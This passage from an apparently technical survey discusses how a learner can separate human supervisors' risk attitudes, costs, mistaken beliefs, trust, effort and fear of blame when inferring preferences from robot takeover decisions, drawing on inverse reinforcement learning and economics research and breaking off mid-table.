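Random slips don't help the learner tell risk attitude from task preferences. When $p \le \alpha$, the takeover formula for CVaR multiplies $p$ by $L/(\alpha\sigma)$ and subtracts $c/\sigma$. The learner can estimate these two numbers exactly from unlimited data, but they depend on four unknowns, $L$, $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and $c$. Given $c = 10$, it can calculate $\sigma$ and then $L/\alpha$, but not $L$ and $\alpha$ separately.

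Above a 50% risk, Ines's score stays at 100 while Tom's keeps rising. But with $\sigma = 5$, both take over practically every time at such risks, so the log looks the same for both. Changing the cost of a takeover doesn't reveal the difference between them until the cost exceeds 100. If it rises to 60, both take over at a 30% risk. At a cost of 120, for example, Ines would rather have the crash than take over, while Tom takes over at any risk above 60%.

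Loss aversion is hidden in a similar way. If the reference point is a clean run, the loss-aversion factor $\lambda$ (2.25 in the 1992 estimates) cancels, so a supervisor with $\lambda = 1$ has the same threshold as one with $\lambda = 5$.

The loss-aversion factor $\lambda$ affects the supervisor's choice when a gain is possible. Suppose a clean run earns the supervisor a bonus of 5, and ignore the curve of the value function and the distortion of probabilities. The supervisor takes over when $\lambda(100p - 10) > 5(1-p)$, so the threshold is 14.3% if $\lambda = 1$ and 12.0% if $\lambda = 2.25$. However, a supervisor without loss aversion who values the bonus at only 2.2 also has a threshold of 12.0%. Offering a certain outcome, such as the bonus of 5 together with a delay that costs 4, can tell these two supervisors apart. A loss-averse supervisor who adds the two amounts together sees a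 gain of 1 and accepts, but the one who values the bonus at 2.2 refuses.

### Certain damage

The same approach works for Ines and Tom. Suppose the robot is about to scrape a shelf and will certainly do 7 units of damage unless the supervisor takes over. Nothing here is random, so risk attitude doesn't affect the supervisor's choice. Ines counts the scrape as 7, which is less than a takeover, so she lets it happen. Tom counts it as 14, so he takes over.

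With $\sigma = 5$, Ines would take over in about 27% of such cases and Tom in about 79%, so one scrape is weak evidence. Over 20 scrapes, Ines would take over five or six times on average and Tom about 16 times.

The learner can vary the amount of certain damage to find the point at which each person is indifferent, which is 10 units for Ines and 5 for Tom. A crash therefore costs them 100 and 200 respectively. The learner can then use the 5% threshold from the uncertain crashes to calculate $\alpha = p^*L/c$, which gives $0.05 \times 100/10 = 0.5$ for Ines and $0.05 \times 200/10 = 1$ for Tom.

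The calculation assumes that a unit of damage matters as much in a scrape as in a crash, but some people may barely mind scrapes and still dread a crash. A more reliable method would be to measure the crash directly, by finding out how many certain takeovers someone would accept to prevent one certain crash. Ines would accept up to 10 and Tom up to 20. An engineer could ask this in a questionnaire or stage the choice in a simulator.

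The supervisor must also believe that the damage is certain and that a takeover will prevent it. If Ines suspects that the scrape could bring down the whole shelf, she again faces a gamble, and mistaken beliefs can be misread as task preferences.

A robot that confuses the two people makes no mistakes in the original aisle, so testing it there won't expose the error. With the scrapes, a robot that has learned Tom's costs but is working for Ines will ask her to take over, at a cost of 10, to prevent damage that she values at 7. If it has learned Ines's costs and attitude but is working for Tom, it will avoid a takeover that costs him 10 and let him lose 14 instead.

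### More than one environment

In their work on learning utilities, Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three problems: inferring a person's utility function when their reward is known, inferring the reward when the utility function is known, and inferring both. They call the third problem the most interesting and challenging, but solve only the first.

Even that problem has no unique answer if the learner sees just one environment. Suppose the learner knows that a takeover costs 10 and a crash costs 100, and that the supervisor maximises expected utility with a threshold of 5%. If $D(z)$ is the disutility of a cost $z$ and $D(0) = 0$, then $D(10)$ must be 5% of $D(100)$. If a takeover cost 50 instead, the threshold would be $D(50)/D(100)$, which the learner knows only to be between 5% and 100%. Knowing that the supervisor is risk-averse narrows this to between 25% and 47%. At a 35% risk of a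 crash, the learner still couldn't predict whether the supervisor would take over.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour in one environment but have no best policy in common in another, whether the new environment has different probabilities or different rewards. Imitating the supervisor's attitude to risk can fail even in the original environment, because a policy that is almost perfect under one of the utility functions may be much worse under the other.

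Observing the supervisor in more environments reduces the ambiguity. Each new takeover cost reveals another point on the curve $D$, so measuring thresholds at every cost from 0 to 100 would trace the whole curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that if the learner knows the reward and sees the person's best policies in every possible environment of a given size, only one utility function fits. Nobody can collect that much data, but the proof shows that the ambiguity comes from a lack of variety in the environments, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

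Some of the variety may come from a supervisor's own history. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step task with monetary rewards, and varied how much they had already earned. Ten of the 15 let past earnings affect their choices. If supervisors do the same with costs, their threshold after an earlier cost of $k$ is

$$p^* = \frac{D(k+10) - D(k)}{D(k+100) - D(k)},$$

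so the same aisle reveals a different part of the curve after a bad morning than after a good one. The 15 participants were colleagues answering hypothetical questions, so the result is only a hint that working supervisors behave this way. A learner that ignores history would mistake such changes for random slips.

### Ambiguous rewards without any risk attitude

Rewards can be ambiguous even if everyone is risk-neutral. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. Take any reward $r$ and any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state. The altered reward

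$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right]$$

leads a noisily rational person to behave in exactly the same way. If the learner knows the discount factor $\gamma$ and the probabilities of each next state $s'$, this is the only ambiguity left.

For example, let $h$ be 20 in a narrow stretch of the aisle and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Every action taken in the narrow stretch then earns an extra 20, and every action that leads into it loses 18, which is what the extra 20 is worth one step earlier, so the two changes cancel. But suppose someone later moves a shelf in the warehouse, and an action that used to lead elsewhere now leads into the narrow stretch. A robot with the altered reward would collect the 20 without having lost the 18, and might go there for no good reason.

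Economists usually solve the problem with an *anchor action*, whose reward they already know in every state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the price of an engine is known. A takeover is a natural anchor for a supervised robot. If its reward is known to be −10 in every state, the data determine the rest of a risk-neutral supervisor's reward. But an anchor isn't enough when the risk attitude is also unknown. Ines and Tom both have a takeover reward of −10, and their takeovers in the aisle still look identical.

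Varying the environment also helps with this ambiguity, but some environments are more useful than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two layouts of the same task. Every reward that fits all the best behaviour in the more informative layout also works in the other, but the reverse isn't true, so a learner trained only in the less informative layout can fail when it moves to the more informative one. The same kind of ambiguity appeared in a test of 200 random layouts. But a learner doesn't always need to know the exact reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the training environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states.

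### Inferring costs and risk together

Singh and colleagues describe a way to infer a person's costs and risk envelope at the same time, from continuous actions such as choices of speed. They write the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as lost time and danger. The learner knows neither the weight $w(h)$ of each feature nor the probability $v(j)$ that the person gives each outcome when preparing for the worst. If $\phi_h^{j}$ is the amount of feature $h$ in outcome $j$, the person's average cost is

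$$\sum_{j}\sum_{h} v(j)\,w(h)\,\phi_h^{j}.$$

The unknown weights and probabilities appear only as products, so the method treats each product $v(j)\,w(h)$ as a single unknown, which makes the equations linear. It then uses each observed action to rule out sets of products, much as the half-space method rules out probabilities when the costs are known.

Once the method has the products of the probabilities and weights, it can separate the two by addition, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so do the weights. For example, a driver might give a 10% probability to a worker stepping out, and weights of 0.25 to lost time and 0.75 to danger.

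| | Lost time | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 0.225 | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| A worker steps out | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The row totals are the probabilities and the column totals are the weights.

The table also provides a check on the answer. In both rows, the figure for danger is three times the figure for lost time. Whenever the products come from one set of weights and one distribution, each row is a multiple of the others, a property called *rank one*. If the program had instead returned 0.2 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.05 and 0.05 in the bottom row, the totals would be the same, but no single pair of weights could have produced those numbers.

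The program doesn't force its answers to have rank one, because that would make the problem much harder to solve. It also doesn't always recover the correct set of products, so Singh and colleagues can't guarantee that the separation works. As a second check, they recommend comparing the separate estimates of the weights that the program produces from each corner of the set it recovers. The person has only one set of weights, so these estimates should lie close together. In a simulation with three outcomes, three features and 200 demonstrations, they clustered tightly around the true weights. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so human data would probably give a less tidy result.

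In this formulation, a takeover log lacks the information needed to recover the weight on damage. The features in the aisle are effort and damage. A clean run causes no damage, so the product of the damage weight and the probability of a clean run is always multiplied by zero. The learner therefore can't find that product, and without it can't add up the damage column to get the weight. A scrape that is certain to happen provides the missing information because damage then occurs in every outcome.

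Some economic models separate risk attitude from costs by assuming that people rank prospects by a single quantile, such as the value at risk at the 95% level. In the aisle, this is zero if the risk of a crash is below 5% and the full cost of a crash if the risk is higher. A supervisor who ranks prospects this way takes over at 5% however bad a crash is, provided it is worse than a takeover. An engineer could work out their attitude to risk exactly from this threshold, but would learn almost nothing about the cost of a crash. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) proposes a statistical method for estimating the quantile together with a person's other preferences, in economic models of choices over time. To use it, an engineer would first need evidence that supervisors like Ines and Tom think in quantiles and never consider how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are.

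### Asking better questions

An engineer who can stage situations can create informative ones instead of waiting for them. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) study a program that sets the probabilities of each action's outcomes, observes which action a person picks, and then designs the next question. The program has a list of candidates, each combining a cost for every outcome with a risk measure made up of one or more CVaRs.

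If the outcomes have only two different costs, no question can tell candidates apart, because everyone picks the action with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, whatever their costs and attitude to risk. Cheng and colleagues prove that with three or more different costs, any two candidates would answer at least one question differently. They first rescale each candidate's costs to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change that candidate's choices. The proof excludes people who consider only the single worst outcome.

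Ines and Tom always agree in the aisle, even though it has three costs (0, 10 and 100), because a takeover there always costs exactly 10. Suppose instead that a takeover costs 10 half the time and nothing the other half, depending on whether anyone is waiting behind the robot. Ines still scores it at 10, because the worst half of its outcomes all cost 10, while Tom scores it at 5. At a 4% risk of a crash, both score letting the robot run at 8, so Ines lets it run and Tom takes over. The learner can therefore tell them apart without staging a situation where damage is certain.

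Cheng and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the best question. The *regret* of an action is how much worse it scores than the best one available. At a 4% crash risk, a takeover has a regret of 2 for Ines, and letting the robot run has a regret of 3 for Tom. The program multiplies the two regrets and looks for the question with the largest product. In this example, that question has a crash risk of 3.75%, where both regrets are 2.5, so neither person is close to indifferent.

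After each answer, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-k \times \text{regret}}$, where $k$ sets how fast it learns. With $k = 1$ and even odds at the start, one takeover at 3.75% would raise the weight on Tom's costs and attitude to about 92%. Randomly chosen questions also lead to the right candidate eventually, but the designed questions did so much faster in simulations. The proofs extend to long sequences of decisions, where the program must also infer how heavily the person discounts the future.

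This is the closest thing to a proof that costs and risk attitude can be learned together, but it holds only if the true candidate is on the list and the person always chooses the best action. Cheng and colleagues leave the case where the person makes mistakes for later work.

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner already knows the costs, and tries to find the risk envelope in fewer demonstrations. With the half-space method, a new demonstration often rules out only distributions that earlier ones have already excluded. Chen and colleagues point out that people often have to react to the robot itself. Before each move, their program simulates many possible human responses and works out the direction in which each would cut the envelope. It then favours robot moves likely to produce cuts in new directions.

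In one simulated run, this led the program to explore part of the envelope by its eighth demonstration. Another run, with randomly chosen moves, had not explored that part after 47 demonstrations. Overall, the method converged faster and more consistently than random moves did. It could speed up measuring Ines's $\alpha$ once a test in which damage is certain has established her costs. It is better suited to a simulator than a road, where braking hard to see how the driver behind reacts would be dangerous.

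### When cautious people seem bold

A learner that knows the costs can still misjudge a person's attitude to risk if it uses the wrong model of their mistakes. Many economists use a *random utility model*, which adds a random error to the expected utility of each option. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that such a model can predict that a more risk-averse person will choose the risky option more often than a less risk-averse one.

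An earlier version of the paper, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), gives the example of a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 dollar and a 10% chance of 60. A standard parameter $\omega$ measures risk aversion, and people with $\omega$ above 0.19 prefer the certain 5 dollars. The model's probability of choosing the gamble falls as $\omega$ rises to 0.75 and increases beyond that. With the simplest version of the formula, the probability is about 22% at $\omega = 0.75$ but 33% at $\omega = 2$. This happens because a large $\omega$ shrinks the differences in utility between these amounts of money, while the random errors stay the same size.

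A person who gambles a third of the time could therefore have an $\omega$ of either 2 or about 0.32. Apesteguia and Ballester found signs of this problem in the choices of 253 people. The group's estimated risk aversion was 0.66 under the random utility model and 0.75 under a model without this flaw. The gap was wider among the most risk-averse people, for whom the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively.

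The better model applies the random error to the person's attitude to risk. In the aisle example, suppose a supervisor's $\alpha$ varies from moment to moment and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. With $L = 100$ and $c = 10$, they take over whenever $\alpha$ is below $10p$, which happens 10% of the time at a 3% risk and half the time at a 5% risk. A supervisor whose $\alpha$ tends to be lower will take over at least as often at every level of risk. However, this model allows no mistakes when the outcome is certain, so Ines would never take over to prevent a scrape of 7. Modellers often add a small chance of a random choice to fix this.

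If attitudes vary like this, a learner may want to know how they are distributed. Economists have known since 2006 that unlimited choice data are enough to recover the distribution for people who maximise expected utility. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, proves that this also holds for a model of disappointment aversion. For another model, weighted expected utility, it holds with three possible prizes but fails with four or more. A wider range of outcomes helps to separate Ines from Tom, but it may not be enough if the learner also allows for more complicated preferences.

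Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that letting each person have their own level of noise doesn't fix the random utility model for the two most common utility functions, one of which is the exponential. In one of their examples, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and makes fewer errors. Offered 10 dollars for certain or an even chance of 4 or 16, she takes the certain amount 65% of the time and he takes it 62% of the time. When all the amounts are tripled, the model predicts that Anne will take the certain amount 69% of the time and Bob 74%. An engineer who fitted such a model to supervisors handling cardboard boxes could be wrong about who would be more careful with forklifts. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other utility functions, such as a sum of two exponentials, that don't cause these reversals.

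Keffert and Schweizer (2024) argue in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that some of this criticism goes too far. The problem disappears if the modeller first converts each option into its certainty equivalent and compares a risky option with a certain one. The takeover formulas for risk-averse supervisors do this, so a more cautious supervisor always takes over more often, provided the result of a takeover is certain.

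When a takeover is itself risky, greater caution can make a supervisor less likely to take over. Suppose the robot has a 40% chance of crashing and a takeover reduces this to 2%, again at a cost of 10. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a supervisor scores letting the robot run at 80 and taking over at 14, so they take over. With $\alpha = 0.02$, they consider only the worst 2% of outcomes, which are all crashes either way. The scores are then 100 and 110, so they let the robot run. Keffert and Schweizer describe a similar case, in which an extremely risk-averse person is almost indifferent between two gambles with the same worst outcome. They conclude that such choices are a poor way to measure risk aversion under any noise model.

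### Acting before the question is settled

A robot may have to act while several explanations of the supervisor's behaviour still fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose considering every reward that fits and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Their method covers only rewards, but the same reasoning applies to pairs of costs and risk attitudes.

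Suppose the robot doesn't know whether it is working for Ines or Tom and is about to cause a scrape of 7. If it carries on and the supervisor is Tom, he ends up 4 worse off than with a takeover. If it asks for a takeover and the supervisor is Ines, she ends up 3 worse off than if it had carried on. The worst-case loss is smaller if it asks, so it should ask. For a scrape of 6, the possible losses are 2 if it carries on and 4 if it asks, so it should carry on.

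Lazzati and Metelli measure how uninformative the data are for a task by the worst-case loss that remains after the best choice. This loss is 3 for the larger scrape and 2 for the smaller one. It is zero for scrapes below 5 or above 10, because Ines and Tom want the same thing in those cases. An engineer whose robot will never cause damage between 5 and 10 doesn't need to find out which of them is holding the controls.

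## Do early takeovers show dislike of risk, or something else?

Ines and Tom both knew how likely a crash was. Most supervisors have to guess, and one who guesses too high can look exactly like one who dislikes risk. Others may step in early because they find takeovers easy, fear blame or have no time to think.

### Exaggerated danger

Suppose a third supervisor, Nadia, is risk-neutral and assigns the same losses as Ines, 100 to a crash and 10 to a takeover, but thinks crashes are twice as likely as they are. When the true probability of a crash is $p$, she expects an average loss of $2p \times 100 = 200p$. Ines knows the true probability but averages over only the worst half of the outcomes, which also gives $200p$. Both take over when the true probability is above 5%.

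The same match exists for every $\alpha$. A risk-neutral person who thinks a crash is $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it is, up to a maximum of 100%, expects an average loss of

$$\min\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\, 1\right) L,$$

which is also the CVaR of letting the robot run. The two people therefore have the same threshold, $\alpha c/L$. If they are equally prone to slips, they also have the same probability of taking over at every level of risk.

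Guaranteed damage distinguished Ines from Tom, who counts a crash as twice as bad as she does, but it doesn't distinguish her from Nadia. Both women count a guaranteed scrape of 7 as 7 and let it happen. They also react identically if a crash becomes worse or a takeover requires more effort.

All these causes can act together. If someone exaggerates the probability of a crash by a factor $b$ and applies CVaR to the result, their threshold is

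$$p^* = \frac{\alpha c}{bL}.$$

With $c = 10$ and $L = 100$, a 2% threshold could come from $\alpha = 0.2$ with accurate beliefs, from risk neutrality with a fivefold exaggeration ($b = 5$), or from $\alpha = 0.5$ with $b = 2.5$.

Ines and Nadia do differ when a crash is no longer the worst outcome for them. Nadia's estimate of the crash risk stays the same whatever is at stake, while Ines gives extra weight to whichever outcome would hurt her most. Suppose each can bet on a simulated robot whose crashes don't otherwise affect her, winning 12 if it crashes and losing 1 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 5%, Nadia believes it is 10%, so she expects to gain $0.1 \times 12 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.3$ and accepts. Ines refuses because in the worst half of the outcomes she always loses 1.

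### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person values an action at its immediate reward plus a discounted sum of $p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$ over the possible next states, where $V(s')$ is how good state $s'$ is to them and $p$ is how likely they think it is. Ordinary choices reveal little about beliefs because these probabilities and values enter only as products. Given one, a learner can often infer the other. The study of supervisors' safe sets, for example, assumed that people wanted to avoid obstacles and inferred how sharply they thought the vehicle could turn. If both are unknown, the learner can't distinguish a doubled probability from a doubled loss without more varied situations or some other source of information.

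Singh and colleagues' method for inferring costs and risk together can sometimes separate the probabilities from the costs, given continuous choices such as speed. But if the method infers a high probability of a crash, the driver may believe a crash is that likely or may only be preparing for one. Distinguishing the two would require testing whether the same probabilities still explain the driver's choices when a different outcome becomes the worst one.

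The supervisor may also have information that the learner lacks. Rawat and Rust explain that economists account for seemingly random choices by assuming that the person sees more of the situation than the researcher does. Suppose one approach in ten crosses a puddle and has an 11% risk of a crash, while the others have a 1% risk. If the log doesn't record puddles, the learner estimates a 2% risk for every approach. A risk-neutral supervisor with accurate beliefs takes over only at the puddles, but in the log these takeovers look like occasional panic at a 2% risk.

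### Newcomers to a robot

People who don't know a robot well may underestimate its ability to get out of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recorded runs, in which the robot met delays and eventually failed, usually by getting stuck. Participants could step in once per run by giving the robot a new waypoint, which ended the run.

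Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, and their timing varied less. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people often gave the robot time to recover. One participant from the middle group waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by itself in that time.

Differences in beliefs or in risk attitudes could each explain the result, but differences in the robot's behaviour can't, because the recordings were identical. Suppose the robot stalls, staying stuck would cost 30 in lost exploration, and stepping in costs 10. An experienced operator who puts the chance of staying stuck at 20% expects to lose 6 and waits. A risk-neutral novice who puts it at 50% expects to lose 15 and steps in. A novice who also puts it at 20% but has $\alpha = 0.4$ scores waiting at $0.2 \times 30/0.4 = 15$ and steps in too.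 Jiang and colleagues didn't measure their participants' risk attitudes or ask how likely they thought the robot was to recover.

The participants' comments support differing beliefs as the explanation, since the people who waited said they expected the robot to recover without help. Novices may also have overestimated how much they could help. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, the middle group 4.2 and experienced operators 6.8. Yet the study found no evidence that the robot explored more after a novice intervened than it did alone. In one tunnel, it did better without anyone's help.

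The evidence for a difference in timing is weaker than the reported $p$-value of 0.006 suggests. The analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them. The choice of tunnel also accounted for about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did. Because people could step in only once, anyone who expected worse trouble later had a reason to wait.

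Experience with the task is different from experience with the robot. In *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (2023), drivers with more than ten years of driving experience were the least willing to hand control to the car. A veteran driver may know little about the automation and have good reason to trust their own driving, so experienced people won't necessarily take over later. Nearly 70% of the participants were students, so the findings may not apply to veteran drivers in general.

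### Trust in the robot

Research on trust describes in more detail how supervisors' beliefs change. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that picked items from grocery shelves. At the same time, the students had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. If they left the robot alone, the team gained 3 points for a success and lost 4 for a failure. If they interrupted it, the team scored nothing. The robot succeeded 96% of the time with easy items and 75% with items behind an obstacle.

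Leaving the robot to fetch a difficult item was worth $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points on average, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would never interrupt. Interrupting makes sense for a risk-neutral person only if they think the robot's chance of success is below 4/7, or about 57%. It also makes sense for someone who knows the odds and has an $\alpha$ below about 0.58. The two explanations are equivalent, as before, because raising the failure rate from 25% to 43% multiplies it by $1/0.58$.

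The students rated their trust in the robot after every trial. Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a model in which trust on the next trial is 0.92 times the current trust plus an amount that depends on what just happened. A success added almost 0.8 and a failure subtracted about 0.4. Trust also rose when the robot asked for help and fell by 0.12 when the student interrupted it.

In the fitted model, the probability of leaving the robot to fetch a difficult item is

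$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.20\,T + 0.40\,G - 2.7)}},$$

where $T$ is trust and $G$ is engagement with the ball task, both on a scale of roughly 0 to 10. With $G = 8$, which is about typical, a student interrupts 21% of the time if their trust is 4 and 9% of the time if it is 9.

A changing belief about the robot can explain why the same person becomes more likely to interrupt after a failure, but a fixed risk attitude can't. Risk attitude and belief can also reinforce each other. Someone who interrupts because they dislike risk never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded, so they have fewer chances to correct a pessimistic belief. After a few weeks, a supervisor who was only cautious at first might come to overestimate the danger.

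People also differ in how they react to the same performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), a study with 51 participants, classed 59.2% of the fitted trust models as ambivalent towards performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. If pessimists react more strongly to failures than to successes, they resemble the learners in Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, who give extra weight to bad surprises. It would be hard to tell from takeovers alone whether this stronger reaction comes from how people form beliefs or from their attitude to loss.

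Trust is hard to identify from behaviour. According to *When To Seek Help* (2024), researchers often fit a hidden state to people's behaviour and label it trust, mostly without directly justifying the label. A state that makes takeovers more likely could equally be fear or fatigue. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the trust inferred from people's behaviour corresponded to the trust they reported, which better supports the label. People were more willing to let the delivery robot work alone when they trusted it, and a long explanation was the best way to restore trust when it was low. If a supervisor takes over less after an explanation, while the odds and payoffs stay the same, their earlier caution probably wasn't just a fixed dislike of risk.

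### Effort and impatience

Some people may step in early because doing so takes them little effort. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten people who held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target. The robot either helped by moving forward or pushed the handle to the left. A screen showed the probability of a push, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Before each attempt, participants could relax or brace by pressing to the right. Bracing took effort, because the researchers set the robot's push at 80% of the greatest force each person could hold for three seconds.

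Five people braced more often as a push became more likely. The other five braced almost all the time, whatever the screen showed. Lin and colleagues describe the second group as strongly risk-averse, but their fitted model suggests a different explanation, that effort had almost no cost for this group. The model scores a success as 1 and a failure as −1, and estimates a cost of effort for each person. That cost was between 1.14 and 1.55 for the people who responded to the odds, and 0.01, the lowest value the program allowed, for those who almost always braced.

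The rewards for success and failure differed by two units, so even a risk-neutral person would brace against a 10% chance of a push if the effort reduced their reward by less than 0.2. One participant who always braced said that they cared only about succeeding and didn't mind the effort. Another said, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance." The first comment suggests that effort mattered little to that participant, and the second suggests distrust of the robot. The second also shows that displaying the odds doesn't guarantee people will act on them.

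The parameters deserve little confidence. The estimates of how people distort probabilities changed a lot when the fitting started from different values, and an ordinary logistic regression fitted the choices about equally well. The model also had no separate parameter for loss aversion. So the study shows that people respond very differently to the same stated odds, but it doesn't show why.

Supervisors may also take over because they are impatient. Suppose a stalled robot is certain to recover after 15 seconds, and its supervisor incurs a penalty of 1 for every second of delay. Taking over at a penalty of 10 is better than waiting at a penalty of 15, even though waiting carries no risk.

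The eight people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues studied behaved more like this than like people reacting to a dangerous move. The researchers tested two rules for predicting takeovers on data they had not used to fit them. One predicted a takeover when the robot had made too little progress over the preceding steps. It caught 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its predictions were right. The other was based on how poor the robot's current action was. It caught 45% of takeovers, and 11.4% of its predictions were right. Random predictions, made as often as people actually took over, were right 8.4% of the time. Lack of progress was the better predictor, but most of the takeovers it predicted did not happen.

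The participants took over when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the result partly reflects the instructions.

Many of the corrections were no better than the robot's own action, and about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Supervisors who overrate their skill will step in too early even if they judge the robot's risk of crashing perfectly. For instance, if a takeover prevents only half of crashes, a risk-neutral supervisor should wait until the risk reaches 20%, but one who thinks it prevents every crash will step in at 10%.

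### Too little time to think

The driving experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that haste alone can make people look cautious. Participants decided whether to avoid a collision, whether to overtake and which route to take. The 54 with no time limit took 3.5 seconds on average and scored about 15% below the best possible.

In the next experiment, also with 54 people, everyone faced three deadlines. The shortfall was 24.4% with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with 0.5 seconds. With less time, people chose the safer option more often when overtaking or picking a route, and followed the car's suggestion more often when avoiding a collision. One participant described just pressing whatever they heard.

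Each person faced every deadline with the same stated accuracy and similar tasks, so a stable dislike of risk can't explain why their choices changed. Either people switch to simple rules when they are rushed, or rushing temporarily changes their attitude to risk. A small follow-up fits the first explanation better, because a beep that changed neither the odds nor the payoffs improved people's scores. They achieved 29% of the best possible score without the beep and 79% when it sounded before the decisions that people tended to get wrong. With eight people and 12 trials per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

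People can be cautious without time pressure, however. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* surveyed people about a yellow light, varying the odds, the time they had and the information they were given. Most people preferred to stop in every condition.

A slow decision can also lead to an early takeover. Someone who needs 3.5 seconds to decide, watching a robot that moves at 2 metres per second, has to start deciding 7 metres before the point where they want to act. If the log records only the distance to the obstacle, they will look more cautious than a quicker colleague.

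### Fear of blame

A supervisor may dread a crash because of what their manager will say. Suppose the damage is a loss of 100 to them, as before, and being the person who let it happen adds a loss of 400. Their threshold is then $10/500 = 2\%$, even though they are risk-neutral and have judged the danger correctly. A robot that attributes the full loss of 500 to the damage will overestimate how much the supervisor minds crashes that nobody could have prevented.

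Fear of blame can also delay a takeover. An operator who expects to be held responsible for anything that happens while they have the controls may prefer to leave a difficult manoeuvre to the robot.

No published experiment seems to have varied who gets the blame while keeping the danger the same. *Willingness to take responsibility* comes close, but its experiment changed who suffers as well as who is responsible. It put drivers in a dilemma where an accident was unavoidable and a takeover could change only whether the driver or pedestrians were hurt. The study also cites evidence that drivers take over more often when a car's driving style conflicts with their preferences. A driver who takes the wheel because the car brakes too late for their taste may not be afraid of a crash.

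### Do lotteries predict takeovers?

One check is to measure people's risk attitudes separately, using gambles with known odds. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gave a standard test, the Holt–Laury survey, to people who had just received an AI's advice while judging whether reviews were genuine. Each question offers a choice between a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first question and rises by 10 percentage points with each question.

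A risk-neutral person switches to the risky gamble when the chance reaches 50%. Someone with a CVaR attitude who waits until 70% has an $\alpha$ between about 0.54 and 0.72. If they have the same attitude in the aisle and judge the danger correctly, they should take over at a risk of between 5.4% and 7.2%. If they take over at 2%, something else must explain the remaining factor of about three. For instance, they might think crashes are three times as likely as they are, or find takeovers easier than the engineer assumed.

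No published study seems to have made this comparison with supervisors' takeovers. *Risk of Automated Driving* (Dixit, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) came closest by relating people's attitudes to risk and perceptions of it to how quickly they took control after the automation failed. But reaction time after a failure mostly reflects alertness and skill, and doesn't show how much danger a person would accept beforehand.

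The comparison would also be hard to interpret if people's attitudes to risk differ between settings, as they did even between kinds of money gamble in Tversky and Kahneman's study. A supervisor may be careful with 2 dollars but relaxed about a robot, or the reverse.

A test that resembles supervision more closely might predict takeovers better. In the balloon task, people pump up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it bursts. Like a supervisor, the player watches the danger grow and decides when to stop. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* cites a large comparison of risk measures in which the balloon task matched people's own reports of their risk-taking better than the other behavioural tasks did.

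The balloon task has the same weakness as a takeover log, though, because players usually don't know how likely the balloon is to burst. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, which used the task as one of four measures of risk preference, explains how to convert the number of pumps into a coefficient of risk aversion. If a player stops early because they expect the balloon to burst soon, that coefficient will partly measure their pessimism.

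### Measurements that would separate the explanations

An engineer who can stage situations can change one condition at a time and see whether the threshold moves. The table shows what should happen to five supervisors who all initially take over at a 2% risk. The fourth follows a fixed rule when rushed and is otherwise risk-neutral. The fifth has the fear of blame described above.

| Why they take over at 2% | They see and trust the true odds | Each takeover costs 10 more | They have time to think | Nobody can learn who let the robot crash |
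|---|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike risk ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
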